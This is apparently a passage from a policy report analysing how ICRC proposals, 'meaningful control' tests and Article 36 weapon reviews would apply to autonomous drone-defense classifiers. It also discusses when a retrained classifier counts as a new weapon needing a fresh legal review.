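The ICRC's proposed limit would affect drone defense more than its wording suggests. An object can be a military objective by nature, such as a missile, tank or warship, or only because of how someone is using it. The ICRC's example of the second kind is a civilian bus that carried soldiers. An autonomous weapon could hit the bus after it had returned to civilian service and become protected again. The limit appeared in early drafts of the elements but not in the July draft.

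A missile flying at a ship is military by nature, and so is a Shahed-136. A photographer's quadcopter with a grenade attached is a civilian product in military use. Read strictly, a rule that limits automatic fire to objects that are military by nature would therefore forbid it against the drones for which developers want classifiers. A quadcopter arguably becomes military by nature once a soldier has rebuilt it to drop grenades, but a radar classifier may give the rebuilt drone and the photographer's the same label, in which case the label would not determine which rule applied.

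The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might allow a classifier with a low, measured error rate in a limited area. Its August paper called for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Whatever the error rate, the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would rule out automatic fire by a turret that also selects "man-sized targets", the secondary focus of the Defense Innovation Unit's project.

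The Stop Killer Robots test raises a different difficulty because it depends on the operator. Bode and Watts found that air defense crews had become passive supervisors long before learned classifiers arrived. If they are right, the Phalanx of the 1980s might also fail a strict version of "meaningful control."

Russia and the United States both hold that existing law suffices, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report from March. Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee in September that he saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of war seeks to limit. Point defenses are a fair example, since a gun that destroys a rocket over a base also protects people living nearby. But existing law sets no numerical limit on how often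 such a gun may fire at the wrong object, so each state would set its own.

### Does a retrained classifier need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish it. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, although the American armed forces review new weapons under their own policy. Türkiye is not a party either, and its delegate insisted in September that the elements' paragraph on legal reviews binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

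A lawyer reviewing a gun with fixed limits on what it may fire at can read those limits and ask what else might meet them. If a classifier decides whether the gun may fire, the lawyer also needs to know its error rate in the places where the weapon will operate. The false-positive rate matters most in this review because a wrongful shot may hit something the law protects, while a missed drone endangers the crew.

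Article 36 speaks of a "new" weapon without defining when a changed one becomes new, and it does not mention software. The case for a fresh review depends on what the change does:

| Change | Case for a fresh review |
|---|---|
| First classifier in the permission role, with wider gates | Strong, because the weapon can now attack objects it used to ignore |
| Adding people or vehicles to the permitted targets | Strong, for the same reason |
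| Retraining on more recordings of the same drones and birds, with the same gates | Weaker, although the new version may err on different objects |
| A model that keeps learning during use | Strong, because the version that lawyers reviewed soon no longer exists |

Reviewing every retrained version from the beginning would be slow and could leave crews with software that misses the enemy's latest drone. Lawyers could instead approve a set of limits: the outer gates, the permitted classes, the kinds of place and a maximum false-positive rate. An update that stayed within these limits would count as the same weapon, but somebody would still have to show that it did. To show that the false-positive rate is no higher than the one in 19,000 used earlier, testers would need about 57,000 harmless tracks with no errors, or fewer new identifications if they can compare the new version with the old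 one.

The timing of legal reviews would also have to change. A notice from the UN's disarmament office for a meeting on military purchasing places these reviews in the procurement phase (UNODA, 2026). But Lockheed Martin describes loading new weights into Aegis on ships already at sea, years after the Navy bought the system, so a review tied to the purchase would examine only the first set of weights.
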